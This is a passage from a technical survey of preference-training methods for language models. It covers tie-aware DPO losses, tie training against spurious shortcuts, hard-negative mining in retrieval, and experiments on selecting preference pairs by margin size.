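Chen and colleagues compared these losses on two translation tasks and one summarization task. For Chinese to English, they had about 16,000 clear pairs, each made of the best and worst of 32 translations, and about as many tied pairs. For French to English, they had about 800 of each. In a tied pair, the translation with the slightly higher score became the chosen response.

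Ordinary DPO did worse when the training data included tied pairs. On all three tasks, the best system had trained on clear pairs alone. The researchers also measured how far each model had moved from its reference, using KL divergence (the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities on responses that the trained model writes). Training on ties kept the model closer to the reference, but its responses were worse at almost every distance from it.

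In theory, training on ties should keep the model close to the reference model. If labellers split evenly on a pair, the best implicit margin is zero, so the model should keep the reference model's odds between the two responses. Models trained on clear and tied pairs with either of the two tie-aware losses performed about as well as models trained on clear pairs with ordinary DPO, and stayed closer to the reference.

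The trained models also handled new ties very differently. For this test, Chen and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper formula to classify held-out pairs of translations as wins or ties from their implicit margins. These are the results with β = 0.1:

| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Ties classified correctly | Standard deviation of the margin on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
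| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

Leaving ties out of training doesn't make a model neutral about them. For translations of almost equal quality, the model trained only on clear pairs typically had a margin of 13, which corresponds to near-certainty that one is better.

Some of the benefit may come from the clear pairs rather than the ties. The threshold α also changes the loss on clear pairs, raising their initial weight from 0.5 to 0.75, which could help by itself.

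### How DPO learns features that don't matter

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, use ties for a different purpose, to stop a model from learning shortcuts. They leave the DPO loss unchanged.

Their theory divides the features of a response into causal ones, which make it better, and spurious ones, which don't. For an essay, clarity might be causal and length spurious. If x is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and w is the change in the model's weights on those features since training began, then the implicit margin is β × w·x, and DPO becomes logistic regression on feature differences. The theory also assumes margins stay small.

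At the start, every pair has the same weight, so the first step moves w along the average of x. If chosen essays are longer on average, the model's weight on length rises immediately. To find out whether it stays up, Moya and colleagues solve for the point where the average gradient is zero:

Σw = (2/β) × μ

Here μ is the average of x, and Σ is the average of x xᵀ. With one causal and one spurious feature, each with an average square of 1 and an average product of ρ, the solution is

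causal weight = (2/β) × (μ_c − ρμ_s) / (1 − ρ²)

spurious weight = (2/β) × (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²)

The table gives some examples, with weights in units of 2/β.

| Case | μ_c | μ_s | ρ | Causal weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen essays are longer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Length goes with clarity, but chosen essays aren't longer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| Both, in balance | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
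| Both, with a larger gap in length | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The first row shows what Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, and the second shows correlation leakage, in which weight that belongs on a causal feature goes to a spurious one. In the second row the model learns to favor shorter responses, which is as irrelevant to quality as favoring longer ones.

The balance in the third row is expected. When the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula and depend only on a causal feature that the model represents exactly, the average difference in length is exactly what length's correlation with clarity would produce, so the spurious weight is zero. According to the theorem, DPO learns spurious features "generically", which allows such exceptions. Real models represent quality imperfectly, so length usually gives them extra information about which response won, and they learn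 to use it.

Extra pairs from the same source make the estimates of μ and Σ more precise, but the solution that training approaches still contains the spurious weight. That weight is harmless as long as length keeps predicting quality, but becomes a problem when that changes. Moya and colleagues tested this on a small neural network by reversing the correlation after training. The network then ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

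### Why random labels on equal pairs help

Tie training adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in their spurious features, and labels one response in each pair as preferred by a coin toss. A developer can also include each pair twice, once in each order.

The two answers about the library's opening time are such a pair. They are equally good, but one is longer. Suppose the model's margin favours the longer answer by 2. If the coin also picks the longer answer, DPO raises the model's preference for length with a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12. If the coin picks the shorter one, DPO lowers that preference with a weight of 0.88. Averaged over many ties, the preference for length falls until the margin is zero, where the two updates cancel. The preference for correctness doesn't change, because both answers are correct. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) use this asymmetry to explain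 the method in a forum post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*.

The coin is essential, because a judge that prefers longer answers would strengthen the shortcut instead.

How much of the spurious weight survives depends on the share of ties in the data, t, and on how much the ties differ in the spurious feature. Let s² be the average squared difference in the ties divided by that in the ordinary pairs. If causal and spurious differences are uncorrelated, then

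share of spurious weight left = (1 − t) / (1 − t + t × s²)

| Spurious difference in the ties, s² | 10% ties | 30% ties | 50% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 5 | 64% | 32% | 17% |

Ties between nearly identical responses, as in the first row, have almost no effect. Two samples from one model often share their length, format and tone, so a developer may have to add differences deliberately to make ties useful. In simulations, Moya and colleagues also got the benefit from pairs that were only nearly tied, as long as the causal differences were much smaller than the spurious ones.

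These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that ties made ordinary DPO worse. But they tested on the same kind of data they trained on, where a shortcut still works and removing it can only lower accuracy. In their translation tasks, the labels also came from an automatic score, so any bias in that score would have affected the ties too. Two equally good translations may also differ in several ways that matter, such as accuracy and fluency, whereas Moya and colleagues' ties differ almost entirely in ways that don't.

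### Choosing between hotels

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a language model by having Llama 3.2 1B choose the better of two hotels from short descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and several other details had no effect on quality, but were almost perfectly correlated with it in the training data. They trained the model on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with added ties that made up 30% of the total. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel when the correlation was the same as in training, absent or reversed.

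| Ties added | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Spurious details follow the small difference in quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Spurious details as different as possible, at random | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Adding ties did not reduce accuracy when the correlation held, and it raised accuracy a great deal when the correlation was reversed. The ties also gave the model more training data, but that can't fully explain the gain, because the two sets of ties were the same size and one helped much more than the other under reversal. In a separate test with five runs per setting, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making them 50%.

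In the last row, the model did almost 4 points better when the correlation was reversed than when there was none. A model that ignored the spurious details would do equally well in both cases, and with 2,000 test pairs, the gap is larger than sampling error would explain. The model may have learned to count new buildings and large lobbies slightly against a hotel, which would help when better hotels have neither.

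### Which ties to use

A follow-up paper by the same group deals with this problem by testing both conditions, and asks which ties are worth training on. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, start from the average update on a tie labelled in both orders. It moves the model's spurious weights by

−(β/2) × tanh(m/2) × (spurious difference)

where tanh is a function that is 0 at m = 0 and approaches 1 as m grows. If the model already scores the two responses equally, the update is zero and the tie teaches nothing. (With a single random label, such a tie still produces an update, but it is pure noise.)

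A strong push doesn't guarantee a good result. The model's other weights readjust, and a tie can even increase its overall reliance on spurious features. Calculating this exactly requires the gradient of every tie and the curvature of the loss, which is expensive for a language model. The paper therefore proposes a simpler rule:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs with DPO.
2. Build a pool of ties by taking chosen responses and changing only their spurious features.
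3. Calculate the trained model's implicit margin on each tie, and keep those with the largest margins in either direction.
4. Label the selected ties at random, add them to the ordinary pairs, and train a new model from the original starting point.

If the spurious differences follow a normal distribution and are correlated in the same way as in the ordinary data, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). The expected benefit at a margin of 3 is about 6 times that at a margin of 1, and 22 times that at a margin of 0.5.

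This reverses the usual reading of the implicit margin. Chen and colleagues looked for ties among existing summaries by finding the smallest margins. Here the developer already knows the two responses are equally good, so a large margin can only be an error in the model.

Moya and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks with Llama 3.2 1B. The first was a new version of the hotel task. The second used pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, with the safe one always preferred. They added blue diamond emojis to the answers, and in training the safe answer usually had more of them. For each task, they built 2,000 ties and averaged the results over three training runs.

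| Ties used | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, no correlation | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Without ties, accuracy on reversed hotels was only 30.5%. The gains with no correlation matter because a model that had only learned the opposite shortcut would not improve there. The rule that needs less computation also did about as well on hotels as the more computationally demanding calculation, and better on emojis.

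Using all 2,000 ties worked better still, so the rule saves training time but doesn't improve on the full set. It doesn't save work in building ties, because the developer has to create and score the whole pool before choosing from it. But on the emoji task, using all the ties lowered accuracy under the original correlation from 96.1% to 92.6%.

The method's last step, retraining from the original starting point, mattered. When the researchers instead continued training the existing hotel model on the ordinary pairs and all 2,000 ties, accuracy under reversal reached only 80.2%. The model's margins on held-out ties didn't shrink, even though its accuracy improved. With only 100 ties, however, continued training worked better, reaching 67.3% compared with 55.9% for a fresh start.

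A single run with the larger Qwen3 4B gave similar results. Choosing the 500 ties with the largest margins instead of 500 random ones raised accuracy under reversal from 27.2% to 62.6% on hotels and from 63.4% to 71.1% on emojis. Nobody has yet shown the effect on a large model or on natural preference data. In both language model tasks, "accuracy" is the share of pairs in which the implicit margin favoured the right response, so the tests don't show whether the model's own writing improved.

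### Objections to tie training

One reader of the forum post by Thornley and colleagues thought that changing the data to weaken a spurious correlation was close to cheating. The authors replied that they do change the data, but in an especially easy way. They argue in the post that random labels act on every spurious feature that differs between tied responses, including features nobody has identified. That follows from the theory, but the experiments all varied features that the researchers had chosen.

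The same reader asked whether the method could separate good responses from ones that only look good to a fallible judge. The authors answered that tie training addresses models that learn the wrong goal from correct labels, and doesn't help a developer find pairs that are truly equal. The reader then suggested that it might still help if, for example, quick judgements had a correlation of 0.8 with real quality and careful ones 0.95. A developer could then train mostly on quick judgements and use careful ones to find ties. The authors agreed that this would make the model rely less on what impresses a hurried judge, but said it couldn't take the model beyond the careful judge's standard.

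Mistaken ties are more dangerous than the post suggests. Thornley and colleagues propose asking a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or AI judges check the result. A judge that overlooks a one-digit error would accept "408 pencils" and "418 pencils" as a tie. Random labels would then teach the model to be indifferent between a right and a wrong sum, because tie training weakens whatever distinguishes the two responses.

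In one alternative the post considers, a developer who can find near-ties works out which response is slightly better and trains on that preference. Thornley and colleagues argue that this takes more work for little gain, and that spurious features are most likely to mislead a judge when the real difference is tiny. Their argument is convincing for ties like the library answers, but not for the pencil answers, where a calculator can show which is better.

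The other alternative is to build pairs in which the better response scores lower on a spurious feature, such as a short correct answer over a long wrong one. If the model's margin favours the wrong answer by 3, DPO corrects it with a weight of 0.95. A tie with the same margin, labelled in both orders, gives a net correction of 0.91 but uses two training examples. These pairs are more efficient, especially when the unwanted preference is already weak, but the developer has to know which feature to counter. Training on too many of them can also make the model averse to the feature, whereas ties stop correcting the model when the margin reaches zero.

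### Labels that are probably right

Between a certain label and a coin toss, there are many labels that are only probably right. If a label has a probability e of being wrong, a developer can train on the pair in both orders and give the reversed label a weight of e:

loss = −(1 − e) × log σ(m) − e × log σ(−m)

This loss is lowest at m = log((1 − e)/e). The best margin is 2.9 if e is 5%, 1.4 if e is 20% and 0.2 if e is 45%. If e is 50%, the best margin is zero and the loss is the same as for a tie labelled in both orders. The *CREAM* method for self-rewarding models works this way, but uses one value of e for all prompts. To treat near-ties differently from clear wins, a developer needs an estimate of e for each pair.

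PLC-DPO, a 2026 method by Cho, Ahn and Yun, bases its estimate on the implicit margin. It handled randomly flipped labels well, but flipped labels on clear pairs are the easiest errors for a model to detect. The method also barely distinguished real human ties from unanimous preferences.

When a model contradicts a label, the model may be wrong rather than the label. If it has learned to favour 418, the correct label looks like an error, and a method that relies on the model could reverse that label. Selective Tie Learning avoids this problem only because the developer knows in advance which pairs are ties.

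Disagreement among reward models can be used to estimate e without relying on the model in training. The uncertainty-normalized margin is the average external margin divided by its standard deviation across several reward models. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user wants to buy a suit and both responses ask a sensible first question. Ten reward models gave an average margin of 0.00019 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the normalized margin is about 0.001. If the models' margins follow a normal distribution, almost exactly half of such models would prefer each response, so e should be close to 50%.

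Pairs with the same average margin can therefore need labels with very different certainty. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.23, about 98% of reward models would prefer the chosen response, so the label should be nearly certain. If the standard deviation is 1, only 69% would prefer it, and the best implicit margin falls from about 4.2 to 0.8.

This calculation treats agreement among reward models as evidence that they are right. If all ten tend to score longer responses higher, they will agree that the longer of two equally good answers is better, and the normalized margin will be large. The best AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* sometimes agreed on a winner where a person had called a tie.

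## What hard-negative mining found about examples that are easily confused

Researchers in image matching and text search dealt with close pairs long before anyone trained language models on preferences. They use contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar items similar embeddings and different items distant ones. Training compares an anchor with a positive, which should match it, and a negative, which shouldn't. In face recognition, the anchor and the positive are photographs of the same person, and the negative shows someone else. In text search, the anchor is a question, the positive is a passage that answers it, and the negative is one that doesn't. A hard negative is one that the network easily confuses with the positive, as a language model might confuse 418 with 408.

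### Early history: the hardest negatives and collapse

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face recognition network with the triplet loss:

loss = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + 0.2)

D is the squared distance between two embeddings, a, p and n are the anchor, positive and negative, and 0.2 is the margin. The loss is zero once the negative is at least 0.2 further from the anchor than the positive is. Suppose the positive is at a distance of 0.5:

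| Negative | Distance from the anchor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.6 | 0 |
| Semi-hard | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The network learns nothing from an easy negative, because the loss stays at zero under any small change to the network, so the gradient is zero. In DPO, the weight on an easy pair never quite reaches zero. Most strangers' faces are easy negatives, so Schroff and colleagues searched for hard ones within batches of about 1,800 faces. They didn't search the whole training set, partly because mislabelled faces would have dominated the results, since two photographs of one person filed under different names look like a perfect hard negative.

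Always picking the hardest negative in the batch could make the network collapse and give every face the same embedding. After a collapse, all distances are zero and every triplet has a loss of 0.2. When the negative is closer than the positive, the loss is above 0.2, so collapsing lowers it. Schroff and colleagues therefore chose semi-hard negatives, which are further away than the positive, but by less than the margin. Triplets with these negatives have a loss below 0.2, so a collapse would raise it.

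In *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) worked out the gradients when a negative almost coincides with the anchor, and found two problems. Their loss is −log σ(S(a, p) − S(a, n)), where S is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. This has the same form as the DPO loss, with similarities in place of rewards.

One difficulty with easily confused examples comes from rescaling every embedding to length one. The update pushes the negative away from the anchor by subtracting a multiple of the anchor from it. If the two already point in almost the same direction, this mostly shortens the negative, and rescaling restores its length. For a small step, 87% of the push remains after rescaling when the angle between them is 60°, but only 9% remains at 5°.

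The other problem is that all the embeddings come from one network, so a change that moves one point also moves its neighbours. Xuan and colleagues call this entanglement and model it by letting part of each change in similarity spill over into the other. Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.60 to the positive and 0.95 to the negative, and the positive and negative have nothing else in common. A small step then has these effects, in units set by the learning rate:

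| | Similarity to the positive | Similarity to the negative |
|---|---|---|
| Change without spillover | +1.28 | −0.20 |
| Change if half of each spills over | +1.18 | +0.44 |

With spillover, the negative also moves towards the anchor, but the loss still falls because the positive moves towards it more. Many such steps can merge all three points. The same thing happens in DPO when an update on a similar pair makes both responses more probable.

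Xuan and colleagues changed the loss so that when the negative is closer than the positive, training pushes the negative away without pulling the positive closer. On Hotels-50K, a set of hotel photographs, the top search result then showed the right hotel 29.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% with semi-hard negatives. Gains on four other datasets, which had fewer hard triplets, ranged from 0.3 to 5.5 points. Part of the trouble with the hardest negatives therefore came from the loss rather than the examples.

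### Wrong answers that were right

Some hard negatives are false negatives, which are items labelled as wrong that are actually right. *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) studied image training without class labels, in which every other image counts as a negative. The hardest 5% of negatives were enough for training. The very hardest of these did harm, because too many showed the same kind of object as the anchor.

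In text search, hard negatives are often relevant passages that nobody has marked as relevant. MS MARCO, a widely used training set, has 8.8 million passages, but people have marked an average of only 1.1 per question as relevant. Developers usually treat the rest as irrelevant and use the ones that a search model ranks highest as hard negatives. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) read the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 questions and judged about 70% of them relevant. For a question about how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the second-ranked unmarked passage gave the conversion. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) describes a query for which 45 of the top 50 passages were relevant.

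Qu and colleagues filtered these passages with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and the passage together. A cross-encoder is more accurate than comparing separate embeddings but too slow for searching millions of passages. They kept a passage as a hard negative only if the cross-encoder scored its relevance below 0.1. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, which is 100 if the first result is always relevant and 50 if the first relevant result is always second.

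| Negatives used in training | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Passages that answer other questions | 33.3 |
| The same, plus unfiltered hard negatives | 26.0 |
| The same, plus filtered hard negatives | 36.4 |

Hard negatives therefore did more harm than good until the researchers checked them. They had trained the cross-encoder on the same incomplete labels, but they picked its negatives at random from the top 1,000 passages, where false negatives are presumably rarer than at the very top.

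Unfiltered hard negatives don't always hurt. *Condenser* (2021) reports gains from unfiltered negatives picked by a better search model. It suggests that better search models find better negatives, but doesn't test this directly.

### Filtering and relabelling since 2025

An easy precaution is to skip the very hardest negatives. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), on models that search page images, describes accepting only negatives whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's, then taking the most similar of those. If the positive's similarity is 0.80, the cutoff is 0.76. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes an older method that samples negatives ranked near the positive, with moderate similarity to the query, because they are informative and less often false negatives.

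But a fixed threshold applies the same cutoff to every query, so it can drop a true hard negative at 96% and keep a false negative at 94%. Newer methods use language models to judge the passages instead. According to *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026), earlier researchers found that this removes false negatives more effectively than a score threshold.

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o-mini to look for false negatives in seven datasets and GPT-4o to recheck the ones it flagged. By the paper's counts, 67% of the MS MARCO examples had at least one false negative, though its text gives 56%. They then trained two search models, E5 with 110 million parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, on differently treated versions of the data. The scores below measure how well each model ranks its top ten results, from 0 to 1, averaged over 16 test datasets. "Unseen"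 refers to the seven test datasets that were not in the training data.

| Treatment of false negatives | E5, all | E5, unseen | Qwen2.5, all | Qwen2.5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 | 0.441 |
| Drop every example that has one | 0.506 | 0.423 | – | – |
| Drop only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 | 0.433 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 | 0.454 |

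Correcting doubtful data helped both models, especially on unfamiliar material, while dropping it helped little or not at all. Discarding a passage wrongly marked as irrelevant loses the useful information it contains.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relabels some negatives and drops others. A language model extracts the part of each passage that answers the question, or marks the passage as having no answer, and then ranks the extracts. A passage whose extract ranks above the original positive's becomes another positive. One with a lower-ranked extract is removed from the training data because it may be partly right, and one with no answer stays as a hard negative. This raised E5's average from 0.508 to 0.521 and that of another 7-billion-parameter model from 0.546 to 0.554.

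For E5, Choi and colleagues report that relabelling alone scored only 0.511 and dropping alone 0.510, and conclude that both steps are needed. The 0.511 figure is doubtful because their results for relabelling alone match, to three decimal places on all 16 datasets, those that Thakur and colleagues published for a different treatment. For the larger model, relabelling alone reached 0.551, achieving most of the total gain.

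The quality of the checker also matters. The best results used Qwen3 32B, but when the smaller Qwen3 8B did the checking, E5's average fell to 0.501, below its score with no checking at all. The smaller model relabelled or dropped 70% of the negatives, compared with 38% for the larger one. Even the better checkers agreed only modestly with people on difficult cases, with a kappa of 0.37 for Qwen3 32B and 0.39 for GPT-4o.

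In most of this work, hard negatives help when they are moderately hard or when someone has checked that they are wrong. Each condition can partly make up for the lack of the other. When labels are unreliable, avoiding the most similar negatives also avoids many that are actually correct. Even the hardest negatives are useful if the labels are reliable and the loss suits them, as in the hotel experiment. *CA-HNM* (2026), a search method, treats a passage's similarity to the query and the evidence that it is wrong as separate properties.

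### Hard negatives in preference training

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, compare a language model to a search model that retrieves likely responses, and a reward model to a slower model that re-ranks them. They order rejected responses from easiest to hardest:

1. an unrelated response
2. a response to a related prompt
3. a wrong response to the same prompt, sampled at a high temperature
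4. a wrong response to the same prompt, sampled at a low temperature

The paper's method searches for a suitable temperature instead of always using the lowest. It achieved a 38.9% relative improvement in the AlpacaEval 2 score, but it also changed the loss and the pool of responses, so we can't tell how much the hard negatives contributed. The ordering also assumes that the rejected response is wrong. If the prompt asks for an essay, a lower temperature makes the two responses more alike, and the rejected one may be just as good.

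Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, define hardness by reward. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, takes about 100 responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and uses the best one as the chosen response. It then draws one rejected response y, with a score r(y), from the others with probability

q(y) = e^(γ × r(y)) / (sum of the same expression over all rejected responses)

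If three rejected responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, sampling with γ = 5 picks the highest-scoring one 99% of the time, γ = 0 picks each equally often, and γ = −5 picks the lowest-scoring one 99% of the time. Zou and colleagues raised γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the model learned from the easiest rejected responses first and the hardest last. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the model trained on close pairs from the start.

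They compared this with ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses, using Llama 3 8B and Anthropic's public dialogue dataset:

| | Ordinary DPO | Hard Preference Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit margin, before multiplying by β | 0.349 | 2.723 |
| Score from a separate reward model | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 3.82 | 3.93 |

The paper treats the wider margin as a sign that the model will produce fewer harmful responses. But the margin measures only how far the model has separated a given pair, and the model's responses scored no better on the separate reward model. The human ratings cover 30 prompts, half from a second dataset. The best evidence for the method comes from an AI judge, though it is hard to reconcile with the flat reward score. The judge preferred the method's responses in 58.7% of comparisons and those of ordinary DPO in 13.6%, and the rest were ties.

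The loss itself may also have widened the margin, because it counts the one sampled response as if it stood for all N rejected ones. With a single draw, the loss is −log σ(m − log N), where m is the implicit margin. For N = 100, the starting weight on each pair is 0.99, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO, so the method would push each pair apart almost twice as hard whichever response it drew. When the researchers used five responses per prompt instead of 100, the margin was only 0.600. That fits this explanation, but a larger pool also supplies harder negatives.

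The end of the schedule also depends heavily on the reward model. If the quality of 100 responses follows a normal distribution, the best is on average 5.0 standard deviations better than the worst but only 0.36 better than the second best. If the scores contain random error as large as the real variation in quality, the highest-scoring response is truly better than the runner-up only about 60% of the time. In the other 40% or so, preference training treats the better response as the worse one, which makes it a false negative.

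Other researchers choose rejected responses more cautiously. *AgenticRec* (2026), which trains a model to recommend products, picks at random from the items that the model wrongly ranked above the user's choice. It does this instead of taking the top-ranked item, partly because that item may be too ambiguous. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), where the negatives were images, using the images most similar to the positive gave worse results than using a mix that included images chosen by the paper's own method.

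The closest parallel to a checked hard negative is in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which trains a model to choose combinations of strategies for making a document more prominent in AI-generated search answers. The researchers can measure each combination repeatedly, so they use a statistical test to find the ones that are reliably worse than the best. Of these, they use the one that differs from the best in the fewest strategies as the rejected example. They discard a case if its best combination doesn't reliably beat using no strategy.

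### Where the comparison breaks down

A developer can often check a mined negative against a fact, such as whether a passage gives the number of kilohertz in a megahertz, or whether the right answer is 408 or 418. Most attempts to use near-correct rejected responses have been in areas where this kind of check is possible. *DiARC* (2026) applies DPO to visual puzzles, rejecting plausible outputs that break the puzzle's rule. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, look for mathematics solutions that are almost right. Their checking program scores six kinds of error, including a wrong final answer, a missing step and a contradiction between steps. They report better results than DPO on unselected pairs for three models with about 1.5 billion parameters.

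The rules for selecting and weighting hard negatives partly conflict. The selection favors wrong solutions in which the model is confident, but the training formula gives more weight to solutions in which it is less confident. The score that helps select hard negatives also leaves out purely numerical mistakes, so a wrong answer of 418 with otherwise sound working would count as less of a hard negative than a confused argument.

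When two essays are equally good, there is no fact to check, so more careful judging may show that they are tied but can't show that the rejected one is wrong. In search training, a developer who finds that a "wrong" passage is just as good can add it to the positives, which is the treatment that worked best for Thakur and colleagues. A preference pair has only one place for a chosen response, so the nearest equivalent is to label the pair a tie.

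Another difference is that contrastive training changes how close existing passages are to a query, while DPO changes how likely a model is to write whole texts. Only the order of the passages affects search results, so the positive and the negative can both move away from the query without harm as long as the positive still ranks first. In DPO, lowering the probability of both responses can make the model's output worse.

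Search models also train on far more easy negatives than preference-trained models do. In *RocketQA*, each MS MARCO question had 4 hard negatives, and the positives for 4,095 other questions in the batch served as further negatives. With those further negatives, the model keeps learning to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones while it learns finer distinctions from the hard negatives. In DPO, each chosen response usually has only one rejected response, so a developer who selects only close pairs removes all the easy comparisons.

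## Experiments on choosing pairs by the size of the gap

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have AI ratings less than 1 point apart. Published experiments support each of three ways to handle those pairs: dropping them, saving them for the end of training, or training on little else.

*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues) reports that pairs with large gaps train better models, and Pang and colleagues report the same. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also drops the hardest pairs, but measures difficulty differently. By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends training on the hardest tenth of pairs. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) advises choosing pairs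 with a wide gap, but not the widest available. Huang and colleagues combine two measures of the gap, as do Deng and colleagues.

| Study | What defines the gap | Data and models | Training and test | Pairs that did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | Reward from an oracle | Base models of several sizes | Reward models, DPO, GRPO | Large gap |
| Pang and colleagues | AI ratings | UltraFeedback; Llama 3 8B | DPO; AlpacaEval | Large gap |
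| Xiao and colleagues | Reward model score, in standard deviations | Self-generated; four models of 7B or 8B | DPO; AlpacaEval | Wide gap, without the worst response |
| Gao and colleagues | DPO loss under a model trained on other pairs | UltraFeedback and a set of 7,000 pairs; models of 3B to 14B | DPO; AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard | Low loss |
| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* | Implicit margin of a separate model | Four public datasets; Gemma 2 2B, Tülu 3 8B | Reward models, DPO; RewardBench, AlpacaEval | Lowest margin |
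| Huang and colleagues | External margin minus implicit margin | Self-generated; Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | SimPO, DPO; AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard | Wide external, narrow implicit |
| Deng and colleagues | External and implicit margins together | Three public datasets and self-generated pairs; models of 3B to 14B | DPO; GPT-4 as judge | Wide by both |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Its implicit reward is β times the response's average log-probability per token.

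### The case for large gaps

Close pairs have less reliable labels, so wide pairs may give better results in an experiment only because their labels are more accurate. Wibisono and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores are correct. Wide pairs still gave better results in reward model training, DPO and GRPO, especially for smaller base models. The advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the widest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on all of them.

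One likely reason, at least for DPO, is that every pair starts with the same weight. Suppose a small step moves 1% of the probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. If the gap in reward is 3, the average reward rises by 0.03. If the gap is 0.2, it rises by 0.002, so it takes 15 such pairs to match one wide pair. (This ignores what the model learns about other prompts, which is most of the point of training.)

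Pang and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary AI ratings. They divided UltraFeedback pairs into three tiers by the gap between the two responses' ratings, sampled 5,000 pairs from each tier and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. The narrower the gap, the lower the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, with or without correction for length. Training on pairs with narrow gaps also reduced the loss more slowly and produced smaller implicit reward margins.

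They then trained Llama 3 and Mistral 7B on 2,000 pairs with exactly equal ratings. Llama 3's length-corrected win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good and to 2.9% when both were poor. Mistral 7B's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with good responses and to 3.3% with poor ones. The changes are small, so some may be due to chance.

Two responses with similar total scores can also differ greatly in which constraints they meet. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) study prompts with several constraints. Suppose a prompt has six, A to F, and one response meets A, B, C and D while the other meets D, E and F, so the scores are 4 and 3. Ordinary DPO on this pair would teach the model to ignore E and F, which only the rejected response meets.

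Their method rewrites the prompt instead of discarding the pair. It reverses every constraint that the chosen response broke, so "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The chosen response now meets all six constraints and the rejected one meets only constraint D, so the gap grows from 1 to 5. The method can rewrite the prompt to favor either response, so even a 3–3 tie yields two pairs with a clear gap.

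Compared with DPO, this method raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 62.5 to 67.1 on SysBench and from 66.7 to 69.2 on Multi-IF, two tests of following instructions over several turns. The wider gap can't explain all of the improvement, because the method also removes contradictory training signals and uses a loss with a larger margin when the responses differ on more constraints. The method works only when a constraint has a clear opposite, and "write a persuasive essay" doesn't have one.

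### How far down to look for the rejected response

Xiao and colleagues give the most direct evidence on self-generated pairs. They had each of four models write 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt and scored the responses with a reward model. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven form 21 kinds of pair. The researchers used DPO to train each of the four models separately on each kind, producing 84 trained models.

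They repeated part of the experiment with 400 responses per prompt for Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 23.8% before training:

| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: 2 deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 deviations above the mean | 28.4% | – |
| 1 above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
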